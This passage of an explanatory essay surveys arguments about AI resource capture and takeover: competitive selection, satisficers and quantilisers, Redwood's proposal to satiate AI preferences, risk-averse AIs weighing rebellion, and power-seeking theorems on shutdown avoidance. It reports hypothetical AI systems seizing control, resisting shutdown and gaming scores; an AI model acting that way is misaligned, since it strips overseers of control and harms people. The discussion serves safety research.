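Covariance measures how strongly two things vary together. A characteristic spreads only to the extent that having it goes along with leaving more copies than average. Selection has most effect when operators with the characteristic and operators without it are both common. In the doubling model, the growing operator's share of the units in use rises from 1 in 100 to 2 in 101 in the first year, a gain of about one percentage point. Later, when it holds half the units, the same doubling raises its share to two-thirds.

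Yudkowsky argued that corporations hardly evolve, even though they compete and sometimes go bankrupt. Much of a company's character comes from its leaders, who can't be copied into new companies. If a company's descendants barely resemble it after four generations, selection has only about that long to build on anything. Cells copy DNA so accurately that a gene with a 3 per cent advantage can take 768 generations to spread and still be there for later genes to build on. He concluded that complex adaptations need several things at once, including large differences in reproduction, accurate inheritance and many rounds of births and deaths.

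He also thought that engineers could prevent self-copying machines from evolving. They could encrypt the instructions so that a single changed bit would scramble the whole program, and a mutant machine would fail instead of spreading. The machines might also use up the planet before enough generations had passed for them to evolve much.

A reader replied that a disaster doesn't require complex adaptations. If somebody builds tiny machines that copy themselves until a separate switch stops them, and one machine loses its switch, its descendants will keep copying themselves. This requires only a single step of selection.

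Both of them seem to be right. Selection among companies won't produce anything as intricate as an eye, but resource capture doesn't require that. The doubling operator takes the whole resource in about 13 doublings without acquiring any new ability. Yudkowsky had conceded as much about self-copying machines, which he feared might consume the Earth and then never evolve into anything interesting.

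AI systems can be copied exactly, so a trait can persist through any number of copies. This makes them fit the conditions for this kind of selection better than companies do in one respect, but they fit worse in another, because selection requires variation and exact copies are all the same. The variation has to come from further training, modifications or developers releasing different models. AI companies provide plenty of it, and buyers then choose among the resulting models.

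Firms may not get the AI they want, even if they choose carefully. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy where profit-seeking firms use AI to automate production, including the production of more AI. Machines programmed to tilt production in favour of machines can then displace those that just produce efficiently. Competition between firms should work against this, because waste costs money. How well it does so depends heavily on how transparent the AI is, presumably because a firm has to see a distortion to reject it.

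Substrate-needs convergence is a more extreme version of the selection argument. It concerns a future AI that mines, refines and manufactures its own replacement parts. Some parts will happen to have side effects that help produce more parts like them, and those parts will become more common whatever the AI as a whole is trying to do. Hardware works across a wider range of temperatures and pressures than human bodies can stand, and manufacturing it involves even harsher conditions. Proponents argue that the planet would gradually drift towards conditions that suit the machinery and kill people. They doubt that the AI's error correction would prevent this, since it would remove only the variants it could detect. One proponent estimates that this would take less than 500 years.

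The argument makes the direction of the drift plausible but gives little reason to trust its speed. Yudkowsky's question about how much selection pressure there would be applies here too. The parts would have to vary in heritable ways that help them multiply, and a system clever enough to run an entire industrial economy would have to fail to notice or correct the trend for centuries. That is possible for subtle effects but harder to believe for effects large enough to make the planet uninhabitable, at least if the AI had any reason to prevent them.

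### Colonists and farmers

Hanson's model of interstellar colonists makes the selection argument more exact. In the model, colonists settle near a star, build up resources there and launch many "seeds" towards other stars. Let G be the average number of new colonies that each colony founds, x the distance between one generation and the next, and T the time between them. Hanson argued that the colonists at the front must be those with the greatest speed, x ÷ T, for which G is at least 1.

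Suppose that each colony at the front founds two new colonies. Some could launch fewer but faster seeds, found slightly fewer than two colonies each and still pull ahead. Their descendants would become the new front, and others could then overtake them in the same way. This stops only when G, the average number of new colonies each colony at the front founds, has fallen to 1. Each of these colonies then sends out a great many seeds, of which on average only one survives to found another colony. All the surplus goes into speed, so the colonists at the front have nothing left for any other plans they may have had for the stars they reached.

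Hanson quotes the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman, who expected selection to favour restraint. They argued that aggressive civilisations would destroy themselves with their own weapons, leaving the galaxy to peaceful ones with little wish to expand. They saw that this peacefulness would have to extend "with very high precision, to every state and every individual". The condition has to be this strict because, as the doubling operator shows, one exception can undo the restraint of all the others.

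Hanson's result depends on many generations of colonists, because the faster ones get another chance to pull ahead in each generation. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that colonists might make very long jumps, leaving few generations between the first colony and the last. Competition would then have less time to change how colonists behaved. That objection is weaker for AI on Earth, where the doubling operator needs only one persistent trait and developers can produce a new generation of models in months.

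Hanson's model differs from Yudkowsky's argument partly in the role of motives. Hanson's colonists at the front burn resources whatever their goals, because those who don't fall behind. The result also differs, because Hanson's model leaves so many resources unused behind the front. He noted that astronomers had found no sign of nearby civilisations intercepting even 1 per cent of their star's light, which fits his model but fits the absence of nearby civilisations just as well.

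Hanson (2008) later argued that the mix of reckless and careful colonists would depend on how strongly our descendants coordinated their behaviour during a crucial era. Coordination therefore adds path dependence to a model that otherwise seems to have only one possible outcome. If colonists agree on rules before they scatter, there may be little variation for selection to act on, whereas a later agreement would have to reach people who are already light years apart.

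Assadi's account of agriculture applies similar reasoning to the past. He calls a future "evolutionary" if competition shapes it in the same unchosen way. This excludes compromises that leave everyone slightly dissatisfied and competition that somebody set up deliberately, such as an election. An evolutionary future isn't necessarily bad.

The biologist Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history. Assadi replies that it wasn't a mistake, because nobody chose it for humanity as a whole. A band of foragers that refused to farm could not stop its neighbours from farming, and Stone Age people had no way to reach a worldwide agreement. Foraging could disappear even if each farming family was making a sensible choice about its next meal.

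Assadi also gives examples of people resisting competitive pressure for a long time. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although he thinks nuclear power is generally safer and would make them more competitive. For centuries, constitutions and religions have kept features that give nobody an obvious advantage. He suggests that modern wealth allows such choices, and that technology changes too fast for selection to spread the most competitive practices before they become obsolete. If growth and invention slow, the pressure could return.

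Assadi disagrees with Yudkowsky most clearly about what AI might do to this process. He thinks AI systems could finally let people choose their future, since the systems need not age or die and could keep the same values indefinitely, and people could reset them if their goals drifted. Some group of people would have to choose those values and succeed in giving them to the AI, which Yudkowsky doubts anyone knows how to do. Assadi is more interested in what happens if competition continues, with or without a superintelligence, because nothing like a world government, strong agreements or strong defences has ended it.

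### When it doesn't matter who takes each step

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), AI researcher Andrew Critch explains how a process can have a predictable outcome that doesn't depend on any particular agent. He compares such a process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives. It can even be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to hold one person back.

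His main example is a "production web" of automated companies. Businesses adopt software that manages their staff, and businesses without it fall behind. Automated companies start trading materials, buildings and power with each other, until they no longer need anything from outside. Their products are cheap, so it is hard to show in court that they have harmed anyone. By the time people agree that the companies are working against them, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies eventually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people, unlike the machines, need to survive.

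Critch then varies the story. In one version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up with the companies, and governments demand detailed reports on what the companies are doing. But countries with looser rules attract more of the companies and their economies boom, so the stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence. The ending stays the same because every version includes competitive pressure to produce.

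Critch explains the catastrophe both as the combined result of many agents' actions and as the result of competition gradually pushing people out. He accepts both explanations, just as chemistry and biology can both describe a human body. The natural remedy under the first is to give every AI a strong preference against harming humanity, while under the second it is to reduce competitive pressure and find ways for companies to cooperate. Yudkowsky focuses almost entirely on the goals of the individual systems. Critch thinks both remedies are probably necessary, because if one AI or company were corrected or shut down, another could take over its role.

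The retellings make the idea clear, but they aren't evidence that the process would be so robust, because Critch wrote the same ending each time. The ending also depends on goals more than the phrase "agent-agnostic" suggests. Competition for customers explains why the companies automate, but not so well why they keep expanding once human customers hardly matter to them. Rivalry within the web could be part of the reason. Critch also says that the companies' real objectives are whatever training left in their software, and that they keep pursuing these after they stop needing people, which makes them much like Yudkowsky's superintelligences.

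In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe a process that depends less on what AI systems want. They argue that economies and governments have served people partly because they couldn't function without people. By their figures, household spending makes up about 70 per cent of US output, and about 60 per cent of output goes to workers. If AI does the work, firms no longer need to pay workers, and workers have less to spend. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens.

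Competition drives each step. A company that insists on human approval for every decision will be slower than one that lets AI decide, and investors will favour the faster company. Firms and students will stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over, which makes the change harder to reverse. Those who resist using AI will eventually lose their place to those who use it. This can happen without any AI planning it, and each AI may be doing exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues therefore argue that making individual AI systems follow their designers' intentions would not be enough.

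People could lose influence without losing resources, if they stayed rich through investments or government payments while AI systems made more and more of the decisions. But AI might also outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Suppose a data centre can make a dollar's worth of goods from electricity for which a household can afford to pay only 30 cents. The data centre will get the electricity even if everyone respects everyone else's property. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about horses, which lost their jobs to cars and could not survive by working for less, because a horse's work wasn't always worth the cost of its hay. In his version, though, a superintelligence could also take the land without paying for it.

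People who own the data centre can still buy food, so this process leads to resource capture only if the profits also stop reaching people. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen as companies use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion in ways that bring them more wealth. These influences already exist, but it is less certain that they would keep reinforcing one another until people could no longer meet their basic needs.

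In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, mainly objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only the feedback that makes matters worse. He says they show people sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition, although history is full of strikes, bans and political movements. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it.

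People also react to what they expect to happen. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if its finances were sound. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a similar upheaval, which he calls a social singularity, before the AI arrives. It could lead to bans in some countries and faster development in others, so the future may branch in ways that a steady trend doesn't capture.

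Kulveit and colleagues considered whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it, and concluded that they might not, because pressure in one part of society spreads to the others. Jedlička is right that this leaves out a lot, but people's reactions don't always make the outcome safer. In his own account of weapons research, the success of the Manhattan Project led governments and businesses to spend far more on military science. Fear of a rival's AI could have the same effect.

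## Can an optimiser have enough? Satiable goals, satisficing and laziness

In the doubling model, one operator never stops wanting more, and Yudkowsky's first premise is that more energy is always of some use to a superintelligence. Many human wants, however, have a limit. A diver whose air supply fails will fight to reach the surface, but hardly anyone stockpiles oxygen once there is enough to breathe. A preference like this is satiable, which means some finite amount of resources fulfils it completely. An AI with only satiable preferences, all needing few resources to fulfil, might run on a few gigawatts and leave the rest of the Sun's energy unused.

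The diver example comes from If Anyone Builds It, where Yudkowsky and Soares give three reasons why an AI would probably not be satisfied. One is that an agent with even one insatiable preference is insatiable overall, even if its other preferences can be satisfied. The diver also wants money, other people's admiration and a better world, and would take much more of each if it were easy to get. Similarly, an AI could achieve almost everything it wanted with the output of one nuclear power station and still have a use for the rest of the universe if one of its goals had no upper limit.

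Another reason an AI may keep using resources after reaching its goal is that it can't be certain it has succeeded. Suppose its only goal is to paint a particular car red. After painting the car, it can still spend energy on becoming more certain that the car is red. Finally, the AI may want the car to stay red, so it can build defences to stop anyone from ever painting it blue, and keep strengthening them in case aliens arrive in a few million years.

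For all three reasons, an agent would accept more resources if it had to give up nothing to get them. But it usually has to give up something, and it may not want more resources enough to do that.

### The cost of one more unit

Take an agent whose utility from x units of a resource is

U(x) = min(x, 1) + 0.001 ln(1 + x).

The first term is a satiable preference, which rises until the agent has one unit and then stays at 1. The second is a weak insatiable preference. The natural logarithm, ln, never stops rising but does so more and more slowly, so above one unit each further unit is worth about 0.001 ÷ (1 + x). If units are free, the agent wants all of them. If each one costs 0.0001 in effort or risk, the agent stops when

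0.001 ÷ (1 + x) = 0.0001, which gives x = 9.

This agent is insatiable in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense, but it stops at nine units. If each unit cost a thousandth as much, it would stop at 9,999. If one unit is all the sunlight that reaches Earth, the Sun gives out about 2.2 billion units, and the agent will take them all only if the last one costs less than about 4.5 × 10⁻¹³. Resource capture therefore requires both an open-ended preference and acquisition costs that keep falling.

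The effort required could well fall that far. A farmer who wants a second field has to clear it, but an AI with factories that build more factories might only have to leave them running. To the agent in the example, having the whole Sun instead of nine units is worth about 0.019. The agent would launch self-copying collectors if the total effort of capturing everything counted for less than that.

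Risk, however, can deter the agent from taking more. With nine units, it already has about 98 per cent of the utility that the whole Sun could give it, so it would refuse to gamble them for the rest if the chance of ending up with nothing were more than about 2 per cent. An agent with strong rivals would probably face at least that much risk, but one that nobody could stop would not.

Removing doubt about a limited goal may justify using fewer resources than pursuing an open-ended preference does. The LessWrong article *Mild optimization* explains that an agent whose utility is 1 if a car is pink and 0 otherwise will still prefer a 0.9999 chance of success to a 0.999 chance. If one more joule always adds a little certainty, this agent meets Yudkowsky's condition for taking all it can. But suppose there is initially a 50% chance that the paintwork has gone wrong, and each round of checks and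 repairs halves the remaining doubt. If each round also reduces the agent's utility by 0.0001, it stops after 12 rounds. If that reduction is a thousand times smaller, it stops after 22. The same thousandfold change took the previous agent from nine units to 9,999.

That comparison depends on how quickly the checks remove doubt, and some doubts would shrink more slowly. Doubt about whether defences are sufficient seems to be one of these, because the protection needed depends on the size of the attacking force, and nobody knows how large an alien fleet would be. Extra defences could therefore stay worthwhile for a long time.

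An AI that did stop might not stop soon enough. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that it could be content with a single solar system, which wouldn't help people if that system were ours. It might also regard humans as a threat, because they could build a rival superintelligence. And it would start on Earth, so the nearest resources would be the ones people live on. The agent that stops at nine units leaves nearly all the Sun's light untouched, but its utility function doesn't prevent it from taking Earth's share as one of the nine.

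### Why "good enough" is no guarantee

A satisficer is an agent that accepts any plan above a set standard, rather than seeking the best one. Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) gives the standard objection to using satisficing to stop an AI from going too far. Suppose a satisficer's standard is an expected total of at least nine paperclips. It meets that standard once it is 90 per cent sure that it has made ten. But if it can rewrite itself, it could also turn into a maximiser, an agent that always picks the plan with the highest expected total. The maximiser would do at least as well at making paperclips, so becoming one also meets the standard. If rewriting itself is simple and making paperclips is complicated, becoming a maximiser may be the easier plan.

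*Mild optimization* calls satisficing "reflectively consistent" but not "reflectively stable", because a satisficer can approve of building either another satisficer or a maximiser. This doesn't require full self-modification, since many steps in an ordinary plan could involve making or hiring something that optimises harder.

Armstrong concluded that people should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless very well-programmed rules stop them from becoming maximisers. His argument doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because it shows only that a satisficer may choose to become a maximiser, not that it will. A satisficer that already has a working paperclip machine meets its standard by switching the machine on, and one of Armstrong's readers objected that it would then have no reason to change. Much depends on how the agent chooses among acceptable plans,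 which the term "satisficer" doesn't specify. An agent that takes the first acceptable plan it finds could behave very differently from one that picks at random.

Another reader invented a game show in which a satisficer does have to change. Sally wants an expected nine paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and she'll get ten if she turns them down. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so she can expect only 8.5. If she first turns herself into a maximiser, she will refuse the nine and get ten, which raises her expected total to nine. The example is contrived, and Sally could avoid the problem by choosing her whole strategy before the toss, which would let her act like a maximiser in that game without becoming one.

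Setting a standard for the expected number of paperclips can also produce odd results. A plan with one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected total of ten, so it meets a standard of nine, although it will almost certainly make none. A designer could prevent this by counting at most nine paperclips in any outcome before taking the average. But if the agent then tries to maximise this capped average, it has a reason to spend resources on becoming surer of its nine, just like the AI with the red car.

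### Robust laziness

A lazy temperament might restrain an AI whatever its goals, just as people who won't make the effort to take over the world are fairly safe to live with. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, from If Anyone Builds It, that such laziness would probably not survive in a superintelligence.

Yudkowsky and Soares start with people who say they have no great ambitions. If such a person found a genie that granted wishes reliably and listed all the side effects first, someone could probably talk them into wiping out malaria. Yudkowsky and Soares also observe, in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, that many lazy people eagerly grab resources in a board game. They infer that many people do little because doing more is hard, not because they want nothing more. In the utility example, such a person is an agent for whom each gain takes a lot of effort.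 A cleverer agent needs less effort for the same gain, so it goes on for longer.

They then imagine someone who hates work and has a reasonable chance of creating a tireless servant to do it all. Laziness would give that person a reason to create the servant. Even someone who didn't mind work might find building a harder-working mind about as easy as doing the job.

These examples are good arguments against relying on an AI's reluctance to exert itself. They apply less to an AI trained to limit its effects on the world, including the effects of anything it builds. Such an AI could find it just as convenient to build a servant and still decide not to because of what the servant would do.

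Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar case, in which a large international project penalises an AI during training whenever it does too much, tries too hard or persists for too long. They predict that this would produce "something like a surface patch", which would wear off as the project pushed the AI to become capable of curing cancer, or as the AI reflected on itself and changed. Their main reason is that "push on reality in this direction" is a simpler and more stable basis for planning than "push a little, but not too much, and don't build anything that pushes harder". They call this a recurring lesson of all the research on the problem, but they cite none of that research, so readers can't easily check such a general claim. They also admit that their analogies are simplified substitutes for a deeper reason that is harder to convey.

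So there is an argument that a system that avoids effort can end up creating a hard-working servant, but the claim that any trained restraint would be shallow is mostly an assertion. It has some indirect support, because satisficing was an obvious way to specify restraint and turned out to be flawed, and because "pick the plan that scores best" is a shorter rule than one with exceptions for overdoing it. But the difficulty of designing restraint by hand doesn't tell us much about what training would produce. Evolution involves no planning, yet it produced animals that stop eating when they are full.

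AI companies also have a reason to train models for some restraint, because every extra step of computation costs money. Current models are not very good at this. *SimulCost* (2026) describes how language models choose settings for physics simulations. Some found an adequate answer early but kept looking for the best one, even though they had been told that every attempt added to the cost. Others stopped as soon as a simulation gave a stable result and missed cheaper solutions. Because the models made mistakes in both directions, the problem looks more like poor judgement about when to stop than a drive to keep going.

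### Designs that try less hard

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed an agent that is less likely to choose to become a maximiser. A quantiliser starts with a range of actions and a probability for each, such as how likely a person would be to take it. It ranks the actions by how well they serve its goal, then picks at random from, say, the top 10 per cent, weighted by those probabilities. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the expected harm from relying on this agent is at most ten times the expected harm from copying the person. If a person in the same job would crash the stock market once in a million trades, the quantiliser would do so at most once in 100,000. A maximiser would crash it every time if that made the most money. Because people very rarely build maximisers, a quantiliser that imitates them will rarely build one either.

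The tenfold limit applies to a single choice. If the agent chooses separately at each step, a disaster that takes six steps in a row could become up to a million times as likely. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games, which matters here because resource capture may happen through a long series of small steps. The starting range of actions matters too. A quantiliser that imitates people is unlikely to enclose the Sun, but it might well clear another field or drill a deeper well, because people often do.

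Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilisers on a simulated car, a hopping robot and a pinball game. In each test, the official score left out part of what the designer wanted. In pinball, for example, a program could run up points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Programs that simply maximised the official score found tricks like this and did badly on the designer's real measure. The quantilisers beat them in all three tests. The strictest quantiliser also did much better than plain imitation of human players with the hopping robot, but the quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation with the car and the pinball game. The theory guaranteed a minimum level of performance only in pinball, so the guarantee was a poor guide to where the method would help.

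Another approach is to cap what an agent can gain. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained small agents to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides the reward for finishing, the agents earned satisfaction by relieving three needs: seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. The needs grew back, but any growth counted against the agent, so its total satisfaction in one attempt could never exceed 0.75. Metoyer then added a button that reset all three needs to zero. The agents learned the task in 2 of 80 training runs with the button, compared with 71 of 80 without it.

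With the ceiling in place, the best strategy was to press the button once or twice and then finish the task, but the agents never learned this and went on acting almost at random. In other runs, a penalty of 0.1 per press was enough to get the agents to finish the task again every time. These were tiny agents in a grid world, and they did too little rather than taking too much. Still, a company that saw this result in a product would have an obvious reason to remove the ceiling or train the agent to try harder.

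A ceiling on utility doesn't necessarily make an agent satiable, either. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AIs to value wealth, w dollars, roughly according to

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w).

The AI's utility can never exceed 1, but it keeps rising with wealth, so the AI always prefers more. The limit makes it less willing to gamble. Suppose it has a 50 per cent chance of seizing the universe and becoming arbitrarily rich, and thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that people will pay what they promise if it cooperates. It would cooperate for an offer of about $394, which comes to roughly 10 cents a day when spread over time. An AI that was certain of receiving $800 would rebel only if its chance of success were above 99.97 per cent.

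Forethought accepts that an extremely powerful AI might be that confident. Such an AI would take everything for a very small gain in utility, as the agent in the earlier example would if the drawbacks of doing so became small enough. Too much risk aversion causes a different problem. A very risk-averse AI might steal $10 when it was almost sure to get away with it, rather than wait for a larger but less certain payment.

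Designers could also make an AI impatient. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a misaligned agent that must decide whether to remove human control. The agent multiplies the value of a reward by a discount factor, γ, for each step it has to wait, and it gains by confronting people only if γ is above a threshold. But the amount of impatience needed could be large. An agent that can double its resources every year, and values them in proportion to their quantity, will keep reinvesting unless it discounts the future by more than 50 per cent a year, so a discount of 5 per cent would be far too small to stop it.

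### Giving an AI what it wants

Redwood Research's 2026 paper *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* assumes that training will leave AIs with some wants that nobody intended. Some of these may be easy to fulfil, such as a desire for a high score from whatever program grades the AI's work. Redwood proposes that developers grant such wants as long as the AI remains useful and they don't catch it undermining their control. Redwood compares these wants to hunger, which doesn't prevent anyone from being a good person but would lead most people to lie or steal if they had no other way to eat.

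In Redwood's main example, an AI wants a reward of 1 and would not risk a guaranteed 1 for anything with more than a 1 per cent chance of leaving it with 0. Developers give it the 1 at the end of each task, plus a small bonus for good work. It will try to seize control only if it thinks success is at least about as likely as receiving the 1 from them. Trust therefore matters, because if the AI were only half sure that the developers would give it the 1, a plan with a 50 per cent chance of success could tempt it.

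Developers would first have to find out what the AI wants. Redwood suggests offering it real choices between a guaranteed payment and a 99 per cent chance of whatever cheap thing it likes best, and adjusting the payment until the AI doesn't mind which it gets. When the proposal's author tried a version of this on Claude Opus 4.6, the model mostly denied having preferences of its own. An AI might deny having preferences because it has none, or because it expects developers to disapprove of them.

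Another problem for the proposal is that an AI can have several preferences at once. Redwood considers an AI whose motivation is 90 per cent a preference that takes few resources to satisfy and 10 per cent an ambitious, misaligned one. Once developers have satisfied the first preference, the ambitious one has much more influence over what the AI does. Redwood therefore favours the method mainly for AIs that can't yet overpower their developers, and says that it is "not an indefinitely scalable solution".

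Redwood's reviewers disagreed most about whether satisfied AIs would still work hard. Some saw no reason to expect them to try less, while others thought it almost certain that they would. An AI that has already been given what it wants may give up when its code fails a test for the tenth time. More training could restore its effort but might also make it harder to satisfy, since an AI that cares intensely about succeeding may no longer settle for a small reward. Redwood concedes that there may be a fundamental trade-off between safety and effort. This is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's view that passivity conflicts with usefulness, although Redwood treats the trade-off as something to test.

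### Whether restraint would last

People can already build restrained systems if the systems are weak, as Carey's quantilisers show, but whether such systems would stay common is a separate question. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) presents a method for adding restraint to language models that are already trained. The method steers a model's answers to meet minimum standards on secondary criteria but still pushes the main objective as far as it can, so it is only partly satisficing. These examples don't show that restraint would hold in a superintelligence, where Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to fail.

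The second question depends heavily on how much performance the people who use the system lose when it is restrained. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects making agents optimise less strongly across the board, because they would plan and act less well at everything. It says this loss would probably be too large to justify the gain in safety. If so, competition would tend to remove this kind of restraint even if it worked perfectly.

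DeepMind is more hopeful about training that ignores results beyond a limited period. An agent trained this way gets no reward for elaborate schemes that produce results later, but it can still do well within that period. In experiments with language models, combining this training with feedback on whether the model's actions deserved approval prevented cheating that took several steps to set up, including in a programming task. The limit matters little to a customer who wants a bug fixed this afternoon, but it may make the system much less useful for a ten-year research programme.

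Limiting an AI's abilities would be harder to sustain. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, within its own model, that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe if it maximises an imperfect stand-in for what people want, unless the stand-in contains an astronomical amount of information about those wants. An agent with suitably limited abilities can pursue the same sort of stand-in and still improve on the present. But AI companies mostly sell greater ability, and a company that stayed within the safe limit would make it easier for others to overtake it.

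An AI that wants little for itself might be just as useful to customers. Forethought notes that people are usually cautious with their own money and don't entirely share their employers' aims, yet employers can still pay them to do useful work. Buyers would have no reason to avoid such an AI if it worked hard for them. But they couldn't easily tell what an AI wanted, so they would have little reason to insist on modest desires, and a developer that skipped the extra training would lose no sales. Judging by the doubling model, even if 99 developers in 100 included that training, their restraint would do little to delay the hundredth developer's system unless they were able and willing to hold it back.

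## How widely resource-gathering follows from having goals: the theorems and their critics

An AI needs restraint only if its goals would otherwise lead it to take more than people can spare. Yudkowsky claimed on Arbital that more resources serve most goals, but he relied on judgement because nobody had counted the goals for which this is true. Several researchers have tried to prove the claim. Their critics mostly accept the mathematics but dispute what it implies about the AI systems that companies will build.

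### When an agent leaves a region alone

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) imagined a universe of separate regions, one of which could be Earth. At each step, an agent chooses an action in every region. Some actions use up resources, some produce them, and some require resources the agent must already have, just as mining an asteroid requires a spacecraft. The agent scores the final state of each region and follows the plan with the highest total score. It is indifferent to a region if that region's score is the same whatever happens there.

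A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region that returns more resources than it uses. Solar panels are an example, because they eventually produce more energy than it takes to make them. If the agent is indifferent to Earth, and a cheap lunch there would provide resources that let it do better elsewhere than it could without them, then all of its best plans include taking resources from Earth.

An agent that cares slightly about Earth will still take its resources if they help it enough elsewhere. Suppose the agent can score 100 points elsewhere without Earth's resources and 103 with them. If nothing that happens on Earth can change its total by more than 2 points, it will take them. If events on Earth can change the total by 4 points, the theorem no longer guarantees that it will.

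So the agent leaves Earth alone only if collecting Earth's resources would use up more than it yields, if the agent has no use for them elsewhere, or if it cares enough about keeping Earth as it is. Larger supplies elsewhere do not protect Earth, because the agent can collect those as well. The theorem thus formalises Yudkowsky's point about Arnault's $77. Benson-Tilsen and Soares note that a square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day, and that the plants and other living matter on it hold about ten times as much chemical energy.

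The theorem shows only that the agent does something in the region that produces resources, and a single solar panel in the Sahara would count. To get closer to a result about resource capture, Benson-Tilsen and Soares add a toy universe in which every region is a row of bits, each 0 or 1. Burning a bit destroys it and releases one unit of energy, which is enough to change another bit from 0 to 1. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It will burn every bit, or all but one, in a region it is indifferent to, as long as the other regions start with at least as many 0s as that region has bits.

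If the region has 100 bits and there are only three 0s elsewhere, the agent has no reason to burn more than three bits. Its preference is satiable, so it strips the region only when there are enough 0s to change elsewhere. The toy universe result therefore depends on something like Yudkowsky's condition that one more joule always helps.

An agent that does care about the region will also interfere with it. It changes the region's 0s into 1s or burns them for energy until at most one 0 is left, which harms any inhabitants who value the 0s. It would trade with the inhabitants only as long as trade brought in more than force would.

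Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their agent is nearly omniscient and always finds the best plan. Their model also lacks a proper account of other powerful agents, treating them only as part of the environment, whose behaviour the agent can predict. This seriously limits what the model can show about many systems competing for the same sunlight.

### Counting goals

The regions model starts with an agent whose goal is known, while a different group of theorems covers agents that could have any goal. A fork in a road is a simple example of how these theorems work.

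Suppose going left takes an agent to a single end state, where it stays for ever. Going right takes it to a junction, from which it can choose any of three other end states. Since nobody knows what the agent values, give each state a random reward, drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. The agent is patient, so only the reward at its final stop matters. It goes left only if the left-hand end state has the highest reward of the four. Each of the four is equally likely to be the highest, so

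P(right is optimal) = 3/4.

With 1,000 end states on the right, the probability of going right would be 1,000/1,001. But an agent that cared only about its next step would compare the left-hand end state with the junction, so it would be equally likely to go either way. The result therefore depends on how patient the agent is as well as on the number of options.

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a general version that doesn't require independent rewards. Four different rewards, such as 10, 5, 2 and 0, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. Six of these put the 10 on the left and 18 put it on the right. The theorem's claim about "most" goals is that, for any starting rewards, at least as many of their rearrangements favour the side with more options as favour the other side.

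The theorem applies only if the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one. This means that we can swap the labels of some pairs of states so that everything the agent could do on the left becomes something it could do on the right. At the fork, swapping the left-hand end state with any of the other three is enough. If the left-hand road instead led to a gamble between two end states, and nothing on the right matched that gamble, the theorem would not apply.

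Turner and colleagues apply the theorem to shutdown, which designers often model as a single state that the agent can never leave. If a patient agent can reach several other permanent states, avoiding shutdown is best under most reward functions. For the same reason, the video game character Pac-Man does best to avoid a nearby ghost under most goals, including goals unrelated to the game's usual score. However, Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

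It is not true by definition that power-seeking is best for most goals, because an action can lead to more power and still be the best choice for only a minority of them. Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a given state as, roughly, how well it could do from there on average across many possible goals. Suppose a main road leads to three towns and a shortcut reaches two of them sooner. The main road keeps more options open, but a traveller who is equally likely to be going to any of the three should take the shortcut two times in three. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives an example with the same odds, in which the action that leads to more power is optimal with a probability of only one in three.

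Trained systems are rarely optimal at complicated tasks, so a theorem about optimal agents might not apply to them. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that a similar counting argument works without assuming optimality. In the paper's simplified Pac-Man, the player can die, eat a cherry or eat an apple. Suppose a goal gives death 10 points, the cherry 5 and the apple 0. Swapping the scores of death and the cherry gives a goal that favours the cherry, and swapping those of death and the apple gives one that favours the apple. So for each goal that favours death, there are two that favour staying alive.

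Turner and Tadepalli call a decision-making procedure retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one. The settings don't have to be goals. One of their examples takes a number from 1 to 6 as its setting and chooses death only if the number is 1. If every setting that leads to the smaller set has n counterparts of its own that lead to the larger set, then at least n times as many settings lead to the larger set. A procedure that chooses death whatever its settings is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

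Training is often retargetable, meaning that developers can change what they reward and get a system that does something else. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more powerful training methods will be more retargetable and may eventually produce systems that seek power over people.

But the theorem covers so many procedures partly because its conditions are weak. Another of the retargetable procedures in the paper picks an ending at random, whatever its settings, which keeps Pac-Man alive two times in three. By the paper's definition, this procedure tends to seek power, although it isn't seeking anything. We can therefore use the theorem to predict where a system is likely to end up, but not whether it would overcome resistance to get there, which is what pursuing a goal hard involves.

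### What random desires favour

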